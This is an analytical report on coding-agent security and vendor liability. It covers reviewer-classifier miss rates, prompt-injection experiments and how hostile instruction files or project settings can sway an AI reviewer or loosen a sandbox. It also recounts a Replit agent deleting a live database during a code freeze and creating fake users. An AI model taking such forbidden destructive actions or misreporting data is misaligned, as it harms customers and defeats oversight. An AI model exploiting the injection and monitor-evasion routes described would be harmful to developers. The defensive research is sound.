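The 81% comes from 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action could affect and how sensitive its target was. It is that high partly because Claude Code doesn't send ordinary edits inside the project to the classifier. Among the kinds of action it does send, the classifier still missed 70.3%, and it blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. This was a small test with Sonnet 4.6, an older model, but it suggests that a reviewer performs poorly when the limits of the user's permission are unclear. The 0.7% for Codex covers only three kinds of attack. With deletion and tampering included, the reviewer missed 9.8%, although OpenAI says most of the missed cases were not serious.

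Anthropic's paid testers did much worse than these reviewers, though a careful person might do better than the reviewers. The testers approved 800 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, and refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that it allowed. Adding one of these testers as a second check would therefore have stopped about one in 20 of auto mode's misses.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because people may choose different modes for different work, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

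Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no permission checks at all, so the resistance came almost entirely from the models rather than from auto mode. Auto-review made a larger difference in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access. The attacks reached the agents through a browser, so the results provide little evidence about hostile instruction files.

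Instruction files are a particular problem for Claude Code's reviewer because it reads CLAUDE.md, which a stranger may have written. A Cursor project can include plain-English guidance on what the reviewer should lean toward allowing, which Cursor combines with the user's own guidance. Whoever writes the project's guidance can therefore influence the model that is supposed to check the agent's work in that project. Vendors could fix this by letting a project's guidance add restrictions but not relax them.

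OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security, since the company's own testers found ways to mislead it. Auto-review also does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox.

### Stronger security instructions

A vendor can also add stronger security warnings to an agent's standing instructions. Roshan and Nagesh (2026) found that stronger security prompts cut the success rate of single-message attacks from 19.48% to 2.60%, a reduction of about 87%. The rate for multi-step attacks fell from 75% to 46.88%, a reduction of about 38%. The percentages fit samples of 77 and 32 attacks, so the exact rates may be uncertain, but the difference between the two reductions is large. Multi-step attacks are probably harder for the model to recognise because each step can look like ordinary work.

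*NameTrap* (2026) supports this doubt about warnings. It tests an attack that uses variable names, the labels programmers give to pieces of data, to steer agents into writing insecure code. The researchers added a security reminder to six agents, all running the same Qwen model. The attack still succeeded 70% of the time for one type of flaw in Aider and for another type in Claude Code. These were among the worst results, and Claude Code wasn't running one of Anthropic's own models, but the reminder clearly didn't protect the agents consistently.

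Changing how an agent handles outside text may help more. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) describes an attack that combines a lure in a tool's description with orders in the tool's output. The attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of tests on most older agent-model pairings. The researchers found that keeping full tool descriptions separate from the agent's instructions was the decisive defence, and that model training helped but wasn't enough.

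### What sandboxes stop and miss

A sandbox limits the damage whether an attacker tricked the model or the model made a mistake. It can also stop one bad session from affecting the next. For example, a misled agent inside Codex's sandbox cannot plant a hook in the settings folders, which are read-only. Claude Code also protects its settings, but in auto mode it lets the classifier approve changes to them.

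Controls on what an agent can read are often weak. By default, Cursor's agent can read files outside the project without asking, and these may contain passwords and keys. On 1 October 2026 Cursor added a mode that asks first, but users have to select it.

Network limits have gaps too. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, Docker's sandbox blocks web traffic unless a rule allows it. But Docker warns that the default rules include broad groups of addresses, one of which covers many Google services. Cursor allows GitHub and the main package registries by default. The Nx attackers collected stolen secrets on GitHub, so a sandbox that allowed GitHub might not have stopped the theft. Administrators can limit the allowed addresses to those a project needs.

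If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can by default retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the permission rules. Users can turn this off with a strict mode. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that version 0.150.0 of OpenAI's Codex CLI made the sandbox on Linux and Windows block forbidden paths instead of allowing them.

A sandbox doesn't limit programs that start outside it, as MCP servers often do. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* says that Copilot's sandbox can cover MCP servers as well as commands. Other vendors could do the same, but this would break some servers that need wider access.

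Finally, the agent's work has to leave the sandbox to be useful. By default in Docker, the agent's changes appear immediately in the developer's real project. Sandboxes can also share a folder of skills, so an agent in one can change instructions that an agent in another later follows. Making the shared folder read-only in every sandbox would prevent this.

### Project settings, helper programs and administrators

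Ignoring a project's dangerous settings protects users without requiring their attention. Claude Code does not let a project's settings skip permission checks or start it in auto mode, although it accepts milder settings, such as automatic approval of file edits. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, reports that Codex has blocked the use of credentials in untrusted projects since August.

Cursor takes a riskier approach. A project's sandbox file takes priority over the user's and can change which sites and files commands may reach. Administrators' policies and some built-in rules still apply, but a stranger's project could loosen the limits a careful user had set. Cursor could fix this by accepting a project's values only when they are stricter than the user's. That would not stop a hostile instruction file, which works through the model and needs no special setting.

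If an agent asks for consent to each helper program separately, a user can accept a project without accepting its servers. The coding agent from Snowflake, a data company, asks for approval once when a user adds a source of plugins, skills or servers. It asks again if a server's configuration changes, but not if a skill, hook or local plugin changes, so an attacker could wait for approval and then alter one of those. Snowflake could make the agent ask again for these changes too, though more prompts would lead to more careless approvals. Or it could use commit pinning, which ties approval to a specific version of the code.

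Managed settings move the decision to an administrator, who has more time to consider it. OpenAI requires its own employees to run Codex in a sandbox, with a network policy that allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for the rest. This only works if the administrator locks the setting. In VS Code, a managed default for the permission level only sets the level at the start of a session, and the user can switch to any other level the organisation permits. Managed settings also don't help a developer who works alone.

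### Credentials, human review and test servers

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use them once stolen, but they don't prevent the theft, and automated attackers need little time. An hour would have been more than enough for the Miasma worm. Limiting each credential to one project would have helped more. Codex's cloud service goes further by providing secrets only during project setup and removing them before the agent starts work.

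People can also review changes to configuration files. Mistral AI advises users to review a project's agent settings like any other code before they trust the folder, especially its MCP servers and tool permissions. A reviewer may well notice a server that a small project doesn't need. But reviewers can miss invisible text, and they never see a change that an attacker writes directly to the repository unless the project requires a second person's approval.

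Headless runs need stricter defaults because nobody can answer a question. According to a Google advisory reproduced by Miggo, Gemini CLI used to trust project folders automatically in such runs, even when checking a stranger's proposed changes. Google changed this but warned that some existing automated systems might stop working. OpenAI has removed an option that let Codex run in its sandbox without approval prompts. The option was never officially documented, but many scripts used it because it was the easiest way to run the agent automatically.

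OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate virtual machines for work that must not share data, with outgoing traffic restricted to approved addresses. This protects the developer's laptop and other projects, but not any secret that the test server needs. Code that leaves the virtual machine may still be unsafe to run elsewhere.

### Official guidance

On 1 May 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). TechInformed reports that the guidance concentrates on critical infrastructure and defence, and names five areas of risk: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

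The guidance tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. According to TinyFish, it recommends "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. For a coding agent, this favours sandboxes, narrow credentials and work that someone can undo. It also counts against relying only on a second model to review the agent's actions, since a reviewer that misses one dangerous action in ten does not limit the damage from the one it misses.

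### One poisoned project under two defaults

Suppose a stranger sends a developer a project with a failing test. The project contains an MCP server that steals keys and a setting that approves the server. The project's instruction file presents a malicious package as a routine part of setup. The developer, whose laptop is signed in to an employer's cloud account, trusts the folder and asks the agent to fix the test.

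A permissive agent accepts the project's own approvals and runs every action outside a sandbox without asking. A restrictive agent can read and edit the project and run commands without asking, but the commands run in a sandbox with the network off. It has no access to the cloud account, and it asks before starting a program that the project names, contacting a new address or changing its own settings.

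| Stage | Permissive default | Restrictive default |
|---|---|---|
| Developer trusts the folder | The server starts and steals the cloud keys | The server waits for separate approval |
| Agent reads the instruction file | If the model complies, the package installs and runs | If the model complies, the installation stops and the agent asks |
| Agent runs the tests | Hostile test code can reach the whole laptop | Hostile test code stays in the sandbox |
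| Session ends | The employer's systems are at risk | The cloud keys are safe if the developer refused both requests |

The restrictive default is safer, but two of its protections still depend on the developer's answers. A developer as careless as Anthropic's testers would probably approve the server. Running the server in the sandbox even after approval would be safer, because the developer's mistake would then expose the project but not the cloud account.

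A second model wouldn't reliably solve the package problem. By default, Claude Code's classifier allows an agent to install packages that a project lists as dependencies, and in this case the stranger could have written the list. The design fault is treating the list as evidence that a package is safe. An agent could instead install packages in a sandbox that contains no keys.

The restrictive default would annoy developers in their own projects, where installing packages and contacting new addresses are normal. A developer who uses the agent all day might switch to full access and forget to switch back before working on a stranger's code. A vendor could reduce this risk by having the agent save looser settings for individual projects, never for the whole computer.

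Even if the restrictive agent does everything right, the hostile test code remains in the project. If the developer later runs the tests in a terminal outside the sandbox, that code can steal the same keys.

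## What responsibility do vendors accept?

Vendors of coding agents fix many of the flaws that researchers report, but agree in their contracts to pay for very little of the damage a flaw can cause. Someone who knows only about the fixes might expect far more help after an attack than the contracts provide.

### How Anthropic handles a security report

Anthropic takes reports about Claude Code through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for security researchers. Under its policy of 7 May 2026, a researcher must send a working demonstration of the attack and reproducible steps. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days, and then decides at its sole discretion whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, Anthropic confirms it to the researcher and fixes it as far as it can. It doesn't promise to publish a CVE or to tell users, and it fixed Plugin4Shell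 without mentioning the flaw in its release notes.

A researcher who reports a real flaw may not be paid for it. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and it pays one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. In May it was also working on a broad fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix would cover them. These rules save Anthropic from paying many times for one mistake, but they also give outsiders less reason to look for variants of a known flaw. That is a drawback, because Claude Code's problem with Git at startup came back after Anthropic had fixed it.

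Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads only to a new warning in the documentation. The product doesn't change, so users have to find the warning and act on it.

Anthropic normally pays nothing for attacks that rely on deceiving people, or for dependency hijacking, where an attacker replaces a package that a program relies on. It also excludes problems with what a model writes, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to break its safety rules), and takes reports of those by email. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name, so it is unclear how Anthropic would class a hostile instruction file that Claude Code follows. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* doesn't cover systems that other companies run, so a researcher who finds a flaw in another company's MCP server has to report it to that company.

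### Is consent the dividing line?

Vendors tend to accept responsibility for what a project does before the user consents, and to treat what it does afterwards as the user's choice. Anthropic accepted CVE-2025-59536, which, according to Miggo, let a project's code run before the user accepted the trust dialog. It rejected TrustFall, in which the code ran just after the user accepted.

Several decisions don't fit this rule. Anthropic treats ways around its permission prompts as vulnerabilities, even though users see those prompts only after trusting the folder. Anthropic and OpenAI both fixed Plugin4Shell, even though the victim had agreed to install the plugin. In both cases, the software went beyond what the user had agreed to.

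Cursor, by contrast, fixed the early setup command that Manifold had reported, but denied that the flaw had any security impact. GitHub also added its warning about invisible characters after first leaving the problem to users.

The timing of consent therefore predicts fairly well whether a vendor will admit a fault, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the vendor will change the product. Vendors also decide how much a user allows with each choice. For example, when Claude Code is in the mode that accepts file edits automatically, it may change a file that another program later runs. Anthropic holds the user responsible for this because the user switched the mode on. That is reasonable if the user understands that editing a file can amount to running a program, but the mode's name doesn't suggest this.

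A vendor can also respond well to a failure without accepting any duty to pay for it. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when no changes were allowed. No attacker was involved. Secure Agentics, a firm that sells security for AI agents, reports that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and that the agent created 4,000 rows of fake users. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company added a planning-only mode and a stricter separation between test and live systems. Secure Agentics also describes a chief executive at another company who assumed that the model's provider would be liable if an agent went wrong, but the providers' contracts give little support for that belief.

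### Caps, warranties and indemnities

The contract that applies depends on the user's plan. Anthropic's consumer terms cover Claude Code users on Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms cover those on Team, Enterprise and API plans. A freelancer with a Pro plan therefore has a consumer contract even while working for a client.

The table compares two contracts each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor (now called Grok Build). Anthropic's are its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service*. OpenAI's are its *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals outside Europe and a business agreement published in May 2025. Anysphere's are its *Terms of Service* for individuals and *Master Services Agreement* for businesses. OpenAI has since replaced its May 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the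 new version to 1 January 2026, and its summary shows the same 12-month cap.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs if a third party makes a claim against them.

| Contract | Date | Most the vendor will pay | Lost data | Claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | 8 October 2025 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Excluded, with all other damages | Any related to the user's use of the service |
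| Anthropic, commercial | 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas | 12 months' fees | Excluded | Those about the customer's data or prohibited uses |
| OpenAI, consumer | 1 January 2026 | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Excluded | Any related to use, but only if the user is a business |
| OpenAI, business | May 2025 | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Not named, but indirect losses excluded | Those about the customer's content, applications or misuse |
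| Anysphere, individual | 13 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Not named, but indirect losses excluded | Those about misuse, breach of the terms or infringing input |
| Anysphere, business | Copy of 4 December 2026 | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Excluded, direct or indirect | Those about infringing data or breach of the agreement |

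Anthropic's consumer contract is the harshest of the six. One clause excludes every kind of damages, including direct ones, and the next caps any liability that remains. The contract also requires a broader indemnity from individuals than Anthropic requires from companies. Secure Agentics writes that Anthropic's customers must cover claims arising from their use of its model's outputs. This fits the consumer terms better than the commercial ones, which limit the indemnity to claims involving the customer's own data and prohibited uses.

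OpenAI does roughly the opposite, and asks individuals for no indemnity unless they are businesses. A freelancer could well count as one.

Business customers get a few promises that individuals don't. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, and Anysphere now gives business customers a similar warranty. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no such promise about performance. A documentation warranty helps only if the vendor promised the failed protection in the documentation, so a vendor can narrow the warranty by describing a risk there.

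Anysphere also promises businesses that it will make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent the transmission of malware through its service. That might cover a compromised update to Cursor itself. It probably wouldn't cover a malicious program in a project that a developer downloaded from GitHub, because Cursor started the program but didn't deliver it.

Vendors' indemnities concern intellectual property. Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere will indemnify a company sued for copyright infringement over AI-written code, subject to exceptions, but none of them offers the same protection to a company whose agent let an attacker into its systems.

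*AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, by Barry, describes much the same pattern for Microsoft and Google. Barry reports that major providers disclaim warranties of accuracy, exclude consequential losses and typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. Microsoft makes users responsible for how they use Copilot's output. Barry doesn't date the terms or distinguish Microsoft's office assistant from GitHub's coding agent, which is also called Copilot, so the summary is weak evidence of GitHub's exact wording.

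### Duties that users can hardly perform

Anthropic's consumer terms make a Claude Code user responsible for all actions the service takes on the user's behalf, and the user agrees not to rely on those actions without independently confirming their accuracy. The company's security documentation also makes the user responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. But in auto mode the user can usually check a command only after it has run, which is too late if the command deleted something.

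Anysphere puts the risk on users more explicitly, since anyone who enables automatic execution of AI-generated code accepts all the risks, including data loss and security vulnerabilities. A related clause makes users bear all the risks of the model's suggestions, and Schneider (2025) traces it to June 2025 in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*. What counts as "enabling" is debatable, because Cursor itself recommends a mode that runs many commands without asking. The automatic-execution clause also covers only code that the AI suggests. If a project's settings file starts a hostile server, the model has suggested nothing, so Anysphere would have to rely on its general liability cap instead.

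OpenAI has more recently added duties for users of "dots", its autonomous agents, which ConductAtlas dates to 30 September 2026. The 13 November version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes users responsible for what dots and "related agentic features" do, and requires them to provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. This standard is more sensible than requiring users to check everything. It is unclear whether Codex counts as a related feature, because in the clause on Codex OpenAI warns only that its code may be subject to other people's licences. OpenAI also treats software that customers install on their own machines as part of its services, so the same limits on liability apply to it.

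Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer of the contract-software company Agiloft, tells Barry that AI vendors took liability caps from ordinary business software. There is a decent case for the caps, because a vendor that charges $20 a month cannot build the value of every database a customer's laptop can reach into its price, and it does not control which keys the customer keeps there. A customer can also back up the data for much less than a vendor would pay to insure it.

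Mark Khater, who heads the Centre for Strategy and Performance at the University of Cambridge, objects that the traditional disclaimer assumes a person controls what the software produces, whereas agents act without a person reviewing each step. His objection applies even more strongly to a startup flaw, where neither the user nor the model chose the harmful action. The vendor wrote the code that started the attacker's program, and only the vendor could have changed it for all users.

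Other software companies accept different degrees of liability. PromptArmor, a security firm that sells alerts about changes to vendors' terms, reports in *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* that Docker disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, whether or not the action was foreseeable. Docker also requires customers to indemnify it against third parties' claims over an agent's actions. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence. This suggests that a vendor can accept some responsibility for a faulty agent and stay in business. Khater advises large customers to negotiate for vendors to share losses and disclose known problems, but an individual developer doesn't have the bargaining power to do this.

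### What marketplaces and plugin authors promise

All three vendors put the risk of third-party add-ons on the user. Anthropic's consumer users use third-party integrations at their own risk, and its commercial customers agree that Anthropic is not responsible for third-party features. OpenAI warns that it has not developed or verified third-party apps. Its *App Developer Terms* bind the developers of those apps, including apps that connect through an MCP server. Anysphere gives no warranty for plugins and extensions.

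Anysphere's *Cursor Marketplace Publisher Terms* divide responsibility for a plugin between Anysphere and the publisher. Anysphere checks each publisher's identity and reviews the plugin's code, but its approval does not certify that the plugin is secure. The publisher promises to use commercially reasonable security practices, keep malware out and report any security incident promptly. If Anysphere removes a plugin, people who have already installed it may keep using it. Anysphere can disable those copies but is not obliged to, even when it knows the plugin is dangerous.

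The publisher must also indemnify Anysphere against losses from any security incident related to the plugin and any user's claim about it. This obligation has no limit, while Anysphere's liability to the publisher is capped at $100. Publishers may not charge for plugins on the marketplace, so a volunteer could owe Anysphere a large sum over a free plugin if an attacker took over the volunteer's account and added malicious code to an update. Few volunteers could pay, so the indemnity probably does more to give Anysphere a legal claim than to compensate anyone.

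These promises run from the publisher to Anysphere, and a user who suffers a loss may not be able to enforce them. The author usually gives the user a licence. Anysphere requires any open-source parts of a plugin to carry a permissive licence such as MIT, BSD or Apache 2.0. Under all three, the author provides the software "as is", without warranty, and disclaims liability for damage. Apache 2.0 makes an exception where the law requires one, and gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples.

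Such disclaimers are reasonable for someone who shares code and earns nothing from it, because many people would stop sharing without them. They are less reasonable for a company that runs a marketplace to make its paid product more attractive and is the only party able to review every plugin.

### Whether insurance fills the gap

A freelancer might have professional liability insurance, which pays when a client blames the freelancer's work for a loss, or cyber insurance, which covers costs such as investigating a break-in and restoring data. Either could cover an attack through a coding agent, depending on the policy's wording. The insurer could deny the claim if the policy excludes losses involving AI, or if it requires the policyholder to keep certain safeguards on and the freelancer had let the agent run commands without asking.

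Khater expects insurers to change vendors' contracts sooner than regulators will. He predicts that insurers will ask business customers to show that the vendor shares the risk, and that customers of vendors who refuse will struggle to get enough cover. Barry cites no insurance policy or claim to support this forecast. If Khater is right, small customers, who cannot negotiate better than the standard terms, could also find it hard to insure against the risks those terms leave them with.

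### A freelancer, a client and the family photographs

Suppose a freelance developer pays $20 a month for an individual plan for a coding agent. One client is a small company that stores photographs for families, and the developer keeps the company's cloud keys on a laptop. While looking for code to reuse, the developer downloads a public project, starts the agent in its folder and accepts the trust dialog. A settings file in the project immediately starts a hostile program, which copies the keys. That night an unknown attacker uses them to wipe the client's database and its backups. Repairs and lost business cost the client $50,000. Its customers lose their photographs, some of which exist nowhere else.

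Suppose also that the freelancer agreed with the client to keep its keys safe and to pay, without limit, for any loss caused by failing to do so. The client's terms cap its liability to a customer at a year's fees. The stranger's project has an MIT licence. If only these contracts count, the losses fall as follows.

| Loss | Who bears it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the keys and investigating the theft | The freelancer | The freelancer promised to keep the keys safe |
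| The client's $50,000 | The freelancer, or the client if the freelancer cannot pay | The same promise, with little or nothing from the vendor |
| The family photographs | The families, apart from a refund of fees | The client's terms limit its liability |
| The vendor's legal costs if the client or a family sues it | The freelancer, under Anthropic's consumer terms | The indemnity covers claims related to the freelancer's use |

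The vendor would owe at most $120 under Anthropic's or Anysphere's terms for individuals, and at most $240 under OpenAI's, which is less than 0.5% of the client's loss. It could easily owe nothing, since Anthropic excludes all damages and OpenAI excludes lost data.

A business account would not help the client much. If the client had its own account with Anysphere and had added the freelancer to it, the cap on Anysphere's liability would rise to a year of the client's fees. But that agreement excludes liability for lost data and lost profits, and it makes the customer responsible for backups. Anysphere lifts the cap for gross negligence, but the exclusion for lost data applies even then.

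The attacker caused the harm but has made no commitments to anyone and would probably be impossible to find. In the original example, neither the client nor the families agreed to the vendor's terms, and every liability cap in those terms applies only as far as the law allows.

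## Who would be liable under United States law?

The freelancer's client and the families could try to sue the vendor in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful harm whether or not they have a contract. American tort law is mostly state law and varies a good deal, so suppose everyone in the example is in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

No court seems to have decided a case like this, though news reports describe plenty of attacks. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026), for instance, describes an extension that gathered information about the user's computer and tried to give attackers access to it. A search of the news turns up no lawsuit over a malicious plugin, and no suit over a poisoned configuration file is widely known. Such suits may exist, since small disputes often settle or go to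 private arbitration. For now, lawyers have to argue from cases about other kinds of harm.

### The attacker and the project's author

The attacker is clearly liable. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets hacking victims sue over losses of $5,000 or more, and the client lost ten times that. But to recover the loss, the client would have to find the attacker, and the attacker would have to be able to pay. The act doesn't help the client against the vendor, because it rules out suits over negligently designed software.

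The project's author may be the attacker, or an honest programmer whose account the attacker stole. A court could find an honest author careless, perhaps for using a weak password, but would probably hesitate to hold a volunteer liable for what the attacker did with free code. Product liability is unlikely to apply to a volunteer, because it covers commercial sellers.

### Was the vendor careless?

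Negligence is the default rule. According to *AB 316*, a briefing for California's state senators by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the victims brought the injury on themselves. The client would have to show that the vendor owed it a duty of reasonable care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

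Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, describes a common test for whether a company fell short, named after the judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm.

Suppose a vendor has a million users, and each year ten of them each cause a $50,000 loss by trusting a folder that contains a hostile server, for a total of $500,000. Adding a separate prompt for each new server would cost the vendor $200,000 a year. If users refused hostile servers as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands (13.6% of the time), the prompt would prevent only $68,000 of losses, and leaving it out would not be negligent. If running the servers in a sandbox cost the same and prevented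 80% of the losses, or $400,000, leaving out the sandbox would be negligent.

These costs are invented, and they leave out the servers that a sandbox would break. But the example shows that evidence of careless clicking weakens the argument that vendors should have asked again, while strengthening the argument that they should have limited what a careless click can do.

The client would also have good evidence that a safer design was practical. Claude Code once let users trust a folder with its MCP servers switched off, and Codex checks each hook separately. Courts generally don't accept a fix made after the harm as proof of negligence, because that could discourage companies from making fixes, but Anthropic had already offered and removed the safer option. The vendor could reply that rival agents also started a project's servers once the user trusted the folder. But following industry custom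 is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them.

### A crime in the middle

The vendor would argue that a criminal caused the loss. A third party's crime can break the chain of causation, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves room keys on an unattended desk can't escape liability by blaming the thief who used one. Because strangers may write hostile projects, vendors ask users whether they trust a folder, so vendors would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

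Courts are more reluctant to make a company protect people from criminals when it did nothing to create the danger. This favours the vendor if the attack was hidden in a project's tests and the freelancer asked the agent to run them, because the same tests would have been dangerous without an agent. It helps the vendor less if its own program started a hostile server without anyone asking it to.

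The freelancer also made a mistake by trusting a stranger's folder on a laptop that held a client's keys, as did the client by issuing keys that could delete its backups. Such mistakes usually reduce a vendor's liability instead of ending it. Suppose the client lost $50,000 and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the attacker, 25% to the freelancer, 15% to the vendor and 10% to the client. In California, the client could in principle collect $45,000 from the vendor alone, because defendants there are jointly liable for economic losses. Many other states would limit the vendor to its own share, or $7,500.

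A jury might blame the freelancer too much. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. The term is a fairly good fit for a user who clicked through a vague question, but less so if the user knew that a stranger had written the project.

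### Is a coding agent a defective product?

Product liability holds companies that sell defective goods to a stricter standard. A company is liable for a manufacturing defect, which is a flaw introduced while making the product, no matter how careful the company was. A design defect generally exists if the company could reasonably have made the product safer, so proving one often resembles proving negligence.

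Amazon Q version 1.84.0 arguably had a manufacturing defect, because an intruder had altered it and Amazon never meant to release that code. Claude Code, however, works as Anthropic designed it when it starts a project's server after the user accepts the trust dialog, so the client would have to argue that the design is defective. This is easier in California than in many states, because once the client shows that the design caused the harm, the vendor may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

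The client could also claim that the vendor failed to warn users, since Claude Code's trust dialog in May didn't mention MCP servers. But the client would have to show that a better warning would have changed what the freelancer did, and the vendor could again point to Anthropic's testers.

All of this assumes that software is a product. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law: "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". A downloaded program isn't tangible, but the Restatement can also cover things that people sell and use in a similar way. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot service Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations.

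That distinction would help a victim of a hostile settings file, because the victim's complaint would be about when the agent's program starts other programs. A vendor could more easily dispute a claim over an instruction file, because the harm depends on how a model responds to text.

Plaintiffs have already brought strict product liability and negligence claims over ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes both, as does a suit by Florida's attorney general, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A court could still reject the product liability theory in either case.

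### Losses that are only financial

The client's most serious problem may be the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from recovering damages for negligence when their loss is purely financial. Without such a rule, one accident could make a company liable to an almost unlimited number of people. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak in Los Angeles led thousands of residents to move out. The businesses couldn't recover their lost profits from the gas company because they claimed no personal injury or property damage.

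The client would reply that the database was its property and that the attacker destroyed it. If the court agreed, the client could claim for the repairs and probably for the business it lost as a result. American courts disagree about whether deleting data counts as damaging property. The claim would be even weaker if the attacker had only copied the database, because the client would still have it.

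California makes an exception if the defendant and the victim have a special relationship, such as when a transaction was meant to benefit the victim. The freelancer's work was meant to benefit the client, but a vendor that sells the freelancer a $20 subscription has probably never heard of the client. Product liability has a similar limit, so calling the agent a product wouldn't avoid the problem.

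The families lost photographs, which look more like property than lost profits do. But courts usually award little or nothing for sentimental value, and a digital photograph rarely has a market price.

### What a disclaimer can do to a stranger

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so the vendor's liability cap shouldn't limit a tort claim by the client or the families, although it would limit one by the freelancer. If the client had its own account with the vendor, the vendor could argue that the client's agreement covered the loss. The vendor's terms still wouldn't bind the families, though the client's terms would.

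The cap might not apply, even to the freelancer, if the vendor deliberately hid a known danger, because California doesn't enforce terms that excuse a company's own fraud or wilful injury. An ordinary design mistake probably wouldn't remove the cap.

If the client won $45,000 from Anthropic, Anthropic could ask the freelancer to reimburse it under the indemnity in its consumer terms. California courts read such clauses narrowly when a company wants someone else to pay for its own negligence, so the freelancer would have a good defence, but would have to pay a lawyer to argue it.

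### The marketplace, the freelancer and an employer

If the hostile server had come in a plugin, the client might also sue the marketplace. Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post, and the marketplace would probably argue that a plugin is someone else's content. That argument is weaker if the claim concerns the marketplace's own conduct, such as promising a security review and doing it badly. The Lines complaint makes a related claim against OpenAI, negligent undertaking, which applies when a company takes on a protective task and performs it carelessly. A disclaimer like Anysphere's, that approval doesn't certify security, may make such a claim harder to win.

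Marketplaces have sometimes faced strict liability for physical goods. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that another company sold through its site. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the package. A marketplace that links to free plugins does much less, so the comparison is limited.

The client could most easily sue the freelancer, because their contract already covers the client's loss. The families have no contract with the freelancer, so they would have to prove negligence and overcome the economic loss rule.

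If the developer had been employed by a consulting firm, the firm would normally be liable for the developer's negligence at work, even if the firm itself had been careful. A company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, so the families would need to show that the client itself was negligent. They could point to the keys that gave access to both the database and its backups.

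### Is an AI agent anyone's agent?

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that, under agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and can be liable for exceeding their authority. For example, a human assistant who is authorized to spend $100 on a delivery but spends $150 may owe the extra $50. A coding agent can't agree to anything or pay anyone, so it isn't a legal agent and nobody can sue it.

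The company that supplies the software could still be an agent, and federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents. Derek Mobley sued Workday after he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with its hiring software and got none of them. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting or advancing candidates, as Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* reports. She let most of the claims continue again in June 2026, but Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits.

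On 10 November Workday asked a judge to stop applicants from suing as a group. It describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case.

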